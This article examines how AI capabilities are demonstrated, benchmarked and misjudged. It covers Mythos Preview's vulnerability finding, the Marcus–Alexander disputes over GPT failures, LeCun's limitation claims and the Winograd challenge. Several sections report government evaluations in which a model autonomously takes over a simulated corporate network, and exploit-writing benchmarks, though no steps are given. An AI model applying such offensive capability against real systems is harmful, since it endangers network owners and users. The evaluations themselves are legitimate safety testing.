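# What AI has been shown to do, what people think it can do, and why experts misjudge it

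## What counts as a demonstrated result, and what counts as an expectation

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for tasks that once only people could do, such as understanding language, writing software or proving theorems. Its most prominent systems today are large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code in reply to instructions. Their abilities have changed quickly, and many statements about what they can do understate or overstate what they have already done. Informed people disagree about what AI can do today as well as where it is going.

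In the spring of 2026, two sets of software experts reached different conclusions about how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, found security flaws in software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried an early version on Firefox's code and fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model identified. Work with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 such fixes, according to a Mozilla statement reproduced in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the Firefox team judged Mythos "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. In the code of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that it found problems to any "higher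 or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had, as quoted in Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

The two verdicts are compatible. Mozilla compared the model with people, and Stenberg compared it with other software. Mozilla also conceded that it had seen no bug an elite human researcher could not have found, as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The code differed as well. Curl is among the most heavily audited code in the world, and several AI scanners had already checked it, which left Mythos Preview little to find. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded that the model was perhaps as good as an elite researcher at finding flaws, and that earlier models were already very good at it.

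### Results, benchmarks and their limits

A demonstrated result is something an AI system has done under stated conditions, with a record that others can check. For example, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

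A demonstrated result includes the conditions of the test. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). Nobody defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside. The institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

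The state of the art is the best demonstrated result on a given task at a given date, under a given test set-up, and it can go out of date within weeks. In April Mythos Preview failed the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on technology that runs industrial equipment. By mid-May a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate network in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute's estimates of the trend went out of date almost as quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin.

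A model's name can also cover more than one system. Epoch AI found that some of the first published scores for "Mythos Preview" came from an early internal version about level with GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Some people who called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal were correctly describing the early version.

Most comparisons of this kind use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. CyberGym, for instance, consists of 1,507 flaws from the history of real programs. The model receives a description of each flaw and scores if it writes code that crashes the faulty program but not the repaired version. Scoring rules differ in ways that headline percentages don't show. Many of the cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI collected count the share of single attempts that succeed, but OpenAI counts a task on one of its own benchmarks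 as solved if any of 12 attempts works.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. The real maximum can be well below 100%, because some tasks contain errors or have no solution. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow the kind of attack it asks for, so Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks. Saturation explains part of the confusion over Mythos Preview. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so even the stronger April version could not score much higher than GPT-5.5 on them. The gap was large on newer, harder benchmarks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and placed the April version seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

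That index mostly measures one skill, writing code that exploits a flaw. The evidence on *finding* flaws is less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities on public record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free usage to find vulnerabilities, and older models on the same budget might have found many of the same bugs. A strong result on one task is therefore a poor guide to performance even on a closely related one.

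An AI system has uneven capability when it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find similar or easier. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about language models, gave the example of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which could not reliably run a timer (Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*). A chatbot's failure to time ten minutes is not evidence that a similar program can't break into a network, although someone who has just watched that failure will find the break-in hard to believe.

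### From the laboratory to common knowledge

Even a solid result takes time to reach people. A company achieves it in its laboratory, announces it, and lets others check it. The company may then release the system to selected users, then to paying users, and finally to everyone for free. At some point the result becomes widely known. Companies skip stages, reorder them, and occasionally reverse them, as Anthropic's releases in 2026 show.

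Anthropic's staff began using a first version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on the model. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, although a data leak had revealed its existence in March, as *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) recalled. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the company did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks before the announcement.

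Anthropic had given the model to external testers, including government organisations, and the AI Security Institute published its results, but most researchers could not test it themselves. Marcus quoted a sceptic who mocked the company's position as "we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself". That complaint is weaker for flaws that developers had already fixed, such as a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system, than for those still unfixed. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew.

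On 2 June, Anthropic extended access beyond its roughly 50 partners to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 9 June it released a different model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which went to vetted partners, are two configurations of one new system (Anthropic, system card, 2026). Fable 5 has safeguards that pass most requests in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers in June could therefore use a Mythos-class model for almost everything except the kind of work Mythos was known for.

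Access for paying users then changed several times. At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge by usage, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to DW. On 20 July Fable 5 became a permanent part of the more expensive plans, which Willison's *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) attributes to competition from a new OpenAI model.

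Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* restricts every Fable model to paid plans, so users of the free plan were still waiting for access in early December, more than nine months after the company's staff first used Mythos Preview. Delays like this are one reason many people judge AI by older and weaker systems. It is harder to establish how far the news itself travelled. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that in February, before the announcement, 96% of US adults had heard at least a little about AI and 48% had heard a lot. Two weeks after the announcement, half of the 2,000 adults in Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) were not familiar with Anthropic's chief executive. Knowing an executive's name is a rough proxy for knowing what the company's models can do, but the two figures suggest that far more people have heard of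 AI than are familiar with the companies that build it.

### Three kinds of expectation

People who argue about AI often confuse three things. The first is a belief about what AI can do now, which present evidence can contradict. For example, the belief that no AI can take over a simulated corporate network by itself was false by April 2026. The second is a forecast of what AI will do by a certain date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The third is a forecast of AI's effects, such as the share of American work hours in which people will use AI in 2030. Effects depend on prices, laws and habits as well as on ability, so someone can correctly forecast what AI can do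 and still be badly wrong about its effects.

The same person can underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects. A programmer might have believed in May 2026 that AI could not find serious flaws in mature software, and also that any model able to do so would set off a catastrophe within weeks of its public launch. Mozilla's 271 fixes show that the first belief underestimated AI's ability. The second overestimated the effects, at least on that timescale. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, a close rival of Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, without any such catastrophe. The second error can reinforce the first, because the programmer may take the lack of a disaster as proof that the ability does not exist.

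A manager may also know the latest test results well, expect AI to transform the firm by Christmas, and see very little change. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI sells AI, and its term implies that the gap comes from how people use the systems. But some of the gap may exist because test scores overstate how useful the systems are.

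### Whose expectations

Research on these expectations compares several groups. AI experts specialise in AI. Domain experts specialise in a field where people apply AI, such as mathematics, biology or, in Stenberg's case, software development. Superforecasters made accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, and usually have no special training in the subject at hand. Researchers compare all three groups with the general public.

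The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025, covers all these groups. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. It also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Fewer than half of the experts thus came from computer science or the AI industry. The public group consisted largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute reweighted their answers to represent the US population.

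LEAP's headline figures are mostly median forecasts. The median is the middle value in a group's forecasts. If five people expect an event in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2040 and 2090, the median is 2030, while the average is 2043. The median is useful because one extreme answer barely moves it, but it doesn't show how widely the group disagrees. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, about seven of them occur. A single surprise is little evidence about calibration, since events with a probability of 10% should happen about one time in ten.

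What a forecast measures also depends on how the question is worded. LEAP asks its panellists how likely it is that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that would outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at an affordable cost. Their answers are forecasts of the panel's future opinion, which may differ from forecasts of whether such a system will exist. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented predictions of this type, about a scenario of rapid AI progress, as if they were plain probabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after readers pointed this out.

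## The claim that commentators treat solved problems as open

A limitation claim is a dated statement that AI, or a kind of AI, cannot do a certain thing. Writers who follow AI closely often complain that prominent commentators make limitation claims about things AI has already done. The complaint is an argument with four premises:

1. On a certain date, a commentator said that AI could not do X.
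2. An AI system had already done X by then.
3. The X that the commentator meant is the X that the system did.
4. The commentator could have known.

If all four are true, the commentator made an avoidable mistake. Often one of them is false. The commentator may have reported only that a particular program failed, and readers took this as a claim about AI in general. If no system could do X on that date, the claim was true when made, even if a new model did X soon afterwards. The two sides may also mean different things by X. A person who says that AI can't do arithmetic may mean that nobody can trust its sums, and one correct sum doesn't disprove that. Finally, a claim can be false when nobody outside a company could have checked it, as with Mythos Preview before its existence leaked.

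### Gary Marcus's tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Gary Marcus faces this complaint more often than any other critic. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a January 2020 essay in The Gradient, he tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by typing the start of a passage and letting the model continue it. When a passage put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When a passage put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24. It continued "I grew up in Hamburg" with a claim to speak fluent English. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark that Marcus had introduced the month before.

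These reports were accurate, so it was true in January 2020 that language models could not reliably do such tasks. Marcus also credited GPT-2 with writing more fluently than any earlier system. But he treated it as a test of whether learning alone can produce intelligence, because it had learned from 40 gigabytes of text with almost no built-in knowledge of language or the world. He concluded that the experiment had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. That advice made sense only if larger models of the same kind would keep failing, an assumption that later models could prove wrong.

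GPT-3 followed within months. In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote about it in MIT Technology Review. *GPT-3, Bloviator* listed six of its failures. In GPT-3's continuations of their prompts, a thirsty person died after drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, a host sawed a door in half to get a table into the living room, and a lawyer with stained trousers went to court in a bathing suit. Another prompt, about two friends choosing a present, came from a 1972 doctoral thesis, and Marcus and Davis wrote that the problem was still beyond AI language technology nearly 50 years later.

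OpenAI put off their requests for access to GPT-3 while giving access to journalists, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. Marcus writes in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that general access came only in November 2021, about 18 months after OpenAI announced the model. Until then, many outsiders could not have checked what GPT-3 could do, whether they wanted to criticise or defend it.

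The six published failures came from a larger set. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 157 tests from 2020, covering about 80 examples. GPT-3 succeeded in 71, failed in 70 and gave flawed answers in 16. People who read only the six examples would hardly have guessed that it passed 45% of the tests. That figure was not a fair estimate of its general ability either, because Davis and Marcus designed the questions to be hard and dropped those that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly.

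In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) reported testing a newer version of GPT-3 on the published failures of GPT-2 and the earlier GPT-3. It got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly one marked them, and he scored it 4.5 out of six on the GPT-3 prompts. He also tried a similar example alongside each GPT-2 prompt, in case OpenAI had corrected the famous ones by hand. He described a cycle in which critics find a simple task that a new model fails, a bigger model solves it a year or two later, and the critics then find a slightly harder one. Alexander said this did not prove Marcus wrong about intelligence, and suggested only that the examples Marcus chose did not identify whatever was missing.

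Davis and Marcus replied by running 80 examples through the newer model, including those GPT-3 had passed in 2020. It succeeded on 50%, failed on 40%, and gave flawed answers on 10%. It gave fewer bizarre answers, but some answers had got worse. In 2020 GPT-3 had worked out that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but in 2022 the newer model answered five.

They also pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so his test could show whether the models had improved but not whether they had got worse. Chance also matters, because the models' answers vary from run to run. A model with an even chance on every question would get at least four out of six right about a third of the time. Davis and Marcus's larger test is better evidence on this point, although they marked it themselves, and strictly. For example, they marked one answer about soup served without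 a spoon wrong because it suggested that the diner might ask for a fork.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the model answered all 15 of Alexander's prompts correctly, including the one from 1972. Marcus and Davis's claim about that prompt was true when they made it in August 2020 and still true of the model Alexander tested in 2022. About two and a half years after they made the claim, it was false.

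Readers of the post suspected that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training, since they were famous by then. One reader reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another noted that the web pages with the questions contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that copied them would have repeated the mistakes. Neither point rules out that OpenAI trained the model on better answers. When GPT-4 appeared, Marcus complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, design or training data, which left outsiders unable to explain its successes or predict its failures.

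### Some right answers or reliable ones

Marcus denied that the newer models had refuted him. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, he granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change". He thought the models still lacked any internal model of the world and that nobody could therefore rely on them. He offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

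The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel thought critics were moving their standard. In *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, Hoel (2022) quoted Marcus's 2012 criticism of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Marcus had written that such systems lacked ways to represent causes, had no obvious way to make logical inferences, and would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling". Hoel replied that deep learning could now do all of these things. Marcus answered that he had not moved his standard and that all his 2012 concerns still stood.

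Hoel and Marcus were talking about the same generation of systems but disagreed about what "can" means. Hoel objected to describing a model as having "only a 30% success rate" when it can produce ten answers within seconds and at least one of them is good. Marcus counted an ability only if it was robust, and he cited research in which neural networks did well on logic tests by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. If each answer has a 30% chance of being right, independently of the others, ten attempts will include at least one right answer about 97% of the time. That helps someone who can recognise a good answer, such as an artist choosing among pictures, but not someone who needs to trust the first answer, which still has only a 30% chance of being right.

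Wording makes a similar difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Marcus's 2022 article in Scientific American, reported that Google's image generator Imagen could not draw a horse riding an astronaut and drew astronauts riding horses instead. Hoel got the picture from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 by asking for a horse riding *on the shoulders of* an astronaut. So whether AI could draw this in 2022 depends partly on whether the user may rephrase the request. Marcus and Davis ran into the same problem in 2020, when GPT-3 correctly called the cranberry and grape mixture safe once they turned the story into a multiple-choice question. They argued that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work.

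Marcus was already complaining about reliability in 2020, so he did not invent that standard after the models improved. However, he never said how reliable a system would have to be. Two experts looking for mistakes can probably find some even in a very capable system, so his proposed bet could not have distinguished a weak model from a strong one. A reader of the GPT-4 post reasonably concluded that if some class of problems will stay hard for these models, somebody should be able to build a benchmark that they keep failing.

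Another reader defended the critics by arguing that nobody has a complete list of what human intelligence includes. People can therefore only judge a claim of human-level AI by looking for abilities that are still missing, so the reader thought it fair to name a new one each time. This is a good defence of the claim that AI is not yet as flexible as a person, but not of the narrower claim that a model can't solve a problem it has just solved.

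### The free chatbot and the paid one

A case from February 2025 came close to meeting all four of the claim's premises. In *ChatGPT in Shambles*, Marcus described asking the free version of ChatGPT for a table of US states with their populations and incomes. The table left out more than half the states. After he complained, ChatGPT produced a longer list without Alaska. When he asked about Canadian provinces, it counted nine vowels in "British Columbia", which has six, and at one point treated *h* as a vowel.

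Marcus also cited Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, who had tested OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites. Operator found the right pages for an expense report and uploaded some items correctly, but then went wrong. Marcus asked whether human-level AI was really imminent if AI couldn't manage Kapoor's expense reports or Marcus's simple tables.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, tried the table questions on o1, a better "reasoning" model that works through a problem and can check its steps before it answers. Todd (2025), in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, pointed out that the free service ran GPT-4o, which dated from May 2024, while he had access to o1 for $20 a month. o1 listed all 50 states and added a column for population density. Todd reported that it could also count the vowels in the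 names of US states, which he used instead of Canadian provinces. He expected that some of the data was still wrong, but the kinds of error Marcus had described did not appear.

Marcus had told his readers that he was using the free version, and he described that program accurately. But his closing question was about what *AI* could do, and by then a model that could make the tables was publicly available at a price he could easily afford. His remark about the tables was therefore false as a statement about AI in general when he made it, and he could have found that out. Todd reported only single successes, however, which show that o1 could make such tables but not how often it would.

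Todd agreed, however, that agents were not yet working well, so Marcus's criticism about expense reports was correct and current.

In his history of the dispute, Todd wrote incorrectly that Marcus had listed 15 problems that GPT-3 could not solve. Marcus and Davis's article printed six, and 15 is the number of GPT-2 and GPT-3 prompts that Alexander retested. Todd also left out Davis and Marcus's full rerun, in which the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%. These errors make progress between the two versions of GPT-3 look smoother than it was. Todd later said in the comments that he had felt unsure about the post after publishing it, and that he and Marcus had "smoothed things over a bit" on Twitter.

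Later that month, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) returned to his broader thesis that pure scaling had failed to produce human-level AI. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. The success of o1 does not settle whether he is right. Todd noted that reasoning models are still language models with a great deal of extra reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. A supporter of scaling can therefore count o1 as progress along the same path, while Marcus can cite the extra training as evidence that scale alone was not enough.

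### Yann LeCun's pushed table

Most claims about AI's limits concern the present, but some are about what it will never do. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked listeners to imagine putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move too. LeCun believed that no text explained this, so a machine trained only on text would never learn it, even if it were as powerful as "GPT 5000". He argued that text contains very little of the information people need about the world, and that babies and cats learn basic physics mainly by watching.

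Because LeCun said "never", later models can refute the claim, whatever the models of 2022 could do. Davis and Marcus's rerun that June provides some early evidence. When one prompt put a sack of potatoes on top of a bag of flour, GPT-3 correctly answered that the baker had to lift the sack off. Its answer to another prompt was to turn a table sideways to get it through a doorway. But when somebody had emptied dishwashing detergent over the flour, it answered that the baker might sift the detergent out. GPT-3 had evidently learned something from text about objects resting on one another, though it applied it inconsistently. That weakens LeCun's premise that text does not contain such knowledge.

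A correct answer to his exact question would be poor evidence today. The interview transcript is itself a text containing the explanation that the object moves because it is sitting on the table, and a model's training data may include it. Many developers also train their models on images and other non-text material, so a correct answer from one of those models would not be evidence about learning from text alone.

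LeCun's wider view did not depend on the table example. He said in Gamble's *AI for the Real World* that training on text alone would never lead to human-level AI, although he accepted that language models work well for coding and mathematics. He called them "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he thought the next advance would need the new, rival approach he favours, which is based on world models. These models predict what state of the world will follow from a given action.

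LeCun's "completely" was too strong by then. Mythos Preview had taken over the AI Security Institute's simulated network, which is hard to do without some ability to anticipate what a command will achieve. LeCun could reply that attacking a computer network is more like coding, which he grants language models do well, than like acting in a kitchen or on a road. His claim would then be about the physical world, and the network attack could not refute it.

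### From a present weakness to a permanent limit

LeCun's example starts from a feature of the language models of its time, that they learned from text, and ends with a limit on every future model of that kind. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin thinks that this kind of step is common. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes how people pick out a real feature of current systems and inflate it into an account of what such systems "are or could become". The six misconceptions are:

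- that language models are just autocomplete
- that their output is bound to be the average of the internet
- that they merely repeat their training data
- that they remember everything about a user, or nothing
- that later training is only a removable filter over a neutral core
- that they think like humans, or understand nothing at all

Each has some truth in it. For instance, developers do first train a language model to predict the next token, but they then train it further on instructions and human ratings, connect it to search engines and other tools, and feed the tools' results back to it. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which combined OpenAI's Codex model with online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who reasoned only from next-token prediction would have badly underestimated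 the combined system.

Lin also distinguishes what a model has learned from the answers it produces under particular settings. People arguing over GPT-3 often confused the two. A model that has the relevant knowledge may use it in one continuation and not in the next, so a single bad continuation does not show that the knowledge is missing.

The distinction between a model's first training and the finished product also complicates both sides of the dispute between Marcus and Alexander. In 2020 Marcus and Davis wrote that more data would bring better language but not "trustworthy intelligence". Alexander's title proposed that greater *size* would remove the mistakes. But OpenAI had also trained the newer GPT-3 to follow instructions, so its improvement on Alexander's questions does not show that size was responsible. It also does not refute Marcus and Davis's claim, which was about data alone,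 but it does count against anyone who expected the language models of the following years to keep making the same mistakes.

In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the last one, chiefly because the models had no model of the world. He added, as a separate point, that avoiding those blunders would not show that the models were approaching human-level intelligence. GPT-4's 15 correct answers are evidence against his doubt about the blunders, but not against his point about intelligence.

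Pinker also said that GPT-3 had no way to represent intentions, and that this was why nobody used it to answer email or write articles. He attributed the lack of use to the model's design, but it soon proved temporary. A study cited by Lin found that about 70% of the journals it examined had adopted policies on AI, but that AI-assisted writing kept increasing.

Some claims about what AI systems cannot do are too vague to test. As of April 2026, policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science stated that these systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The policies name no task and no standard of success, so no result could disprove the statement. Lin recommends asking which task is at issue and how reliably a specified system performs it.

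Lin's paper classifies commentators' mistakes and gives examples, but does not measure how often commentators make each one. It explains how a commentator can go from a true observation to a false prediction. Lin criticises both people who treat language models as budding minds and people who dismiss them.

### Old models in new publications

Even a commentator who relies on a recent publication can be out of date. The model may already be old when somebody tests it, the results take time to appear, and other authors may cite them years later.

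These delays vary considerably across the cases above. Marcus published his 2025 test on the day he ran it, but GPT-4o was already about nine months old. Marcus and Davis's article on GPT-3 appeared three months after OpenAI first described the model, which is fast even for a magazine article.

The delay is much longer in Lin's paper, which appeared in the seventh issue of *PNAS Nexus* for 2026. Several of its test results come from GPT-4, which was more than three years old by then. These include a 2024 trial in which doctors used the model for diagnosis. GeneGPT relied on the still older Codex. This does little harm to Lin's argument that tools and working methods change what a model can achieve, because results from an old model can support that as well as results from a new one. But the scores would mislead a reader who took them as a guide to what AI could do in 2026.

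These individual cases do not give an average for the field. They do suggest that quick publication is not enough to keep such claims current, since even the one published fastest described a model that its maker had already improved on. A claim about what AI cannot do is easier to judge when it names the model and the date of the test.

Reports of failure also go out of date faster than reports of success. Later systems can usually do what earlier ones did, so an old report of a success tends to remain a fair guide, while an old report of a failure may be wrong by the next release. People who learn about AI from old studies will therefore underestimate it more often than overestimate it. There are exceptions. GPT-3 could count the frogs on the log in 2020, but its successor got them wrong two years later.

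## Whether passing a test shows the ability

When a model solves a problem that a critic said was beyond it, the critic can accept the result but argue that the model still lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. This is the sceptics' best defence because it can be true however many tests a model passes, but for the same reason it can also become an excuse for never changing their minds.

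### The AI effect and construct validity

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as requiring intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI. Whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve some other problem, she wrote, critics replied that this was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made the same point around 1970. People usually quote him as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, but his own wording, reproduced in a book from Packt, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

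The popular version of Tesler's saying is about what gets called AI. Packt's example is A* search, a method of finding routes that counted as AI research in the 1960s and is now considered an ordinary algorithm. Nobody misjudges A* search because its label changed. Tesler's own version is about what people count as intelligence, and changing that standard can hide a failed prediction.

Dropping a test of intelligence after a machine passes it can be reasonable. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 and could do nothing except play chess. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had changed their standard after the fact, but they had also learned that a machine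 can play chess at the highest level without general intelligence. It is still a mistake to drop a test and act as if one had never predicted anything from it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers want it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of people. A test that lacks construct validity doesn't measure the ability, whether or not a machine has passed it. In the AI effect, by contrast, people change the standard because a machine has passed. This is easy to confuse with a complaint about validity, since critics tend to inspect a test closely only after a machine passes it. But a critic who questions a test's validity names a way to pass without the ability, and other researchers can check whether the machine passed that way.

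The complaint is hard to settle when people disagree about the ability. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers, mostly academics, between November 2024 and January 2025. The respondents largely agreed on what intelligence involves: 86% chose generalisation, 83% adaptability and 83% reasoning. Only 29% agreed that current language-model systems were intelligent, and more than half thought the systems lacked each of those three qualities. Respondents who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to call the existing ones intelligent. Højer and colleagues add that researchers still have no solid method for designing valid tests of loosely defined abilities such as reasoning. A sceptic will therefore nearly always find something wrong with a test of reasoning, whether or not the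 model that passed it can reason.

### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a well-known version of the sceptics' defence in his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He distinguished a system's performance on a task from the competence we would expect of a person who performed it equally well. A person who says that a photo shows people playing frisbee in a park can also say what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether it is edible. An image-labelling program of the time could produce the same caption but could not answer those questions. Brooks thought that people constantly infer this wider competence from performance on one task, and so overestimate AI.

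Three years later, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone used the distinction in the opposite direction. Linguists had introduced it partly to explain failures. A speaker who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar but has run out of memory. Firestone argued that machines can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. For example, image classifiers confidently label pictures that look like nonsense to people. But a classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say that the picture merely looks a bit like a baseball. When Firestone and a colleague gave people a choice of labels and asked them to guess which one the machine had picked, people did much better than chance. He recommended that researchers put people and machines under the same constraints before comparing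 them.

The distinction therefore favours neither side. Brooks's version is a warning to anyone impressed by a single success, and Firestone's is a warning to anyone who collects failures, as Marcus did with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

People can also use the distinction between performance and competence to protect any belief from evidence. A sceptic can dismiss every success as mere performance, and an enthusiast can blame every failure on the set-up. Brooks avoided this by naming further questions that a competent system should be able to answer. Chatbots that accept pictures now answer his frisbee questions easily. Anyone who relied on that example in 2017 should accept that the machines have that much competence, or name harder questions and say what right answers would show.

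### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge shows the problem unusually clearly because its designers wrote down in advance what a pass would mean. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in a 2012 paper. They wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation and can do well by bluffing.

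Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer to the suitcase. The two sentences share almost all their words, so a program should not be able to get both right just by knowing which words tend to occur together. The designers tried to choose questions whose answers are obvious to people but hard to find using statistics from large collections of text. They thought that a program with human-level accuracy would very probably be thinking in the same sense that people do.

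At the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, far below the 90% required for the prize. By 2019, several language models had passed 90%, after their developers trained them further on similar questions. Much of that training used WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 such questions written by paid online workers.

Davis and Morgenstern returned to the challenge in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), written with Vid Kocijan, Thomas Lukasiewicz and Marcus. They accepted that machines had beaten it, but concluded that the machines had done so without acquiring general common sense, and that the challenge had been a weaker test of it than its designers had hoped.

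There was separate evidence for their conclusion, though it could look like the AI effect. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed parts of the sentences that a reader needs to answer correctly, and models still did better than chance. Scores also fell when models earned a point only for getting both sentences of a pair right. So some of the models' success came from accidental clues in the wording, which Elazar and colleagues could have found whatever the models had scored.

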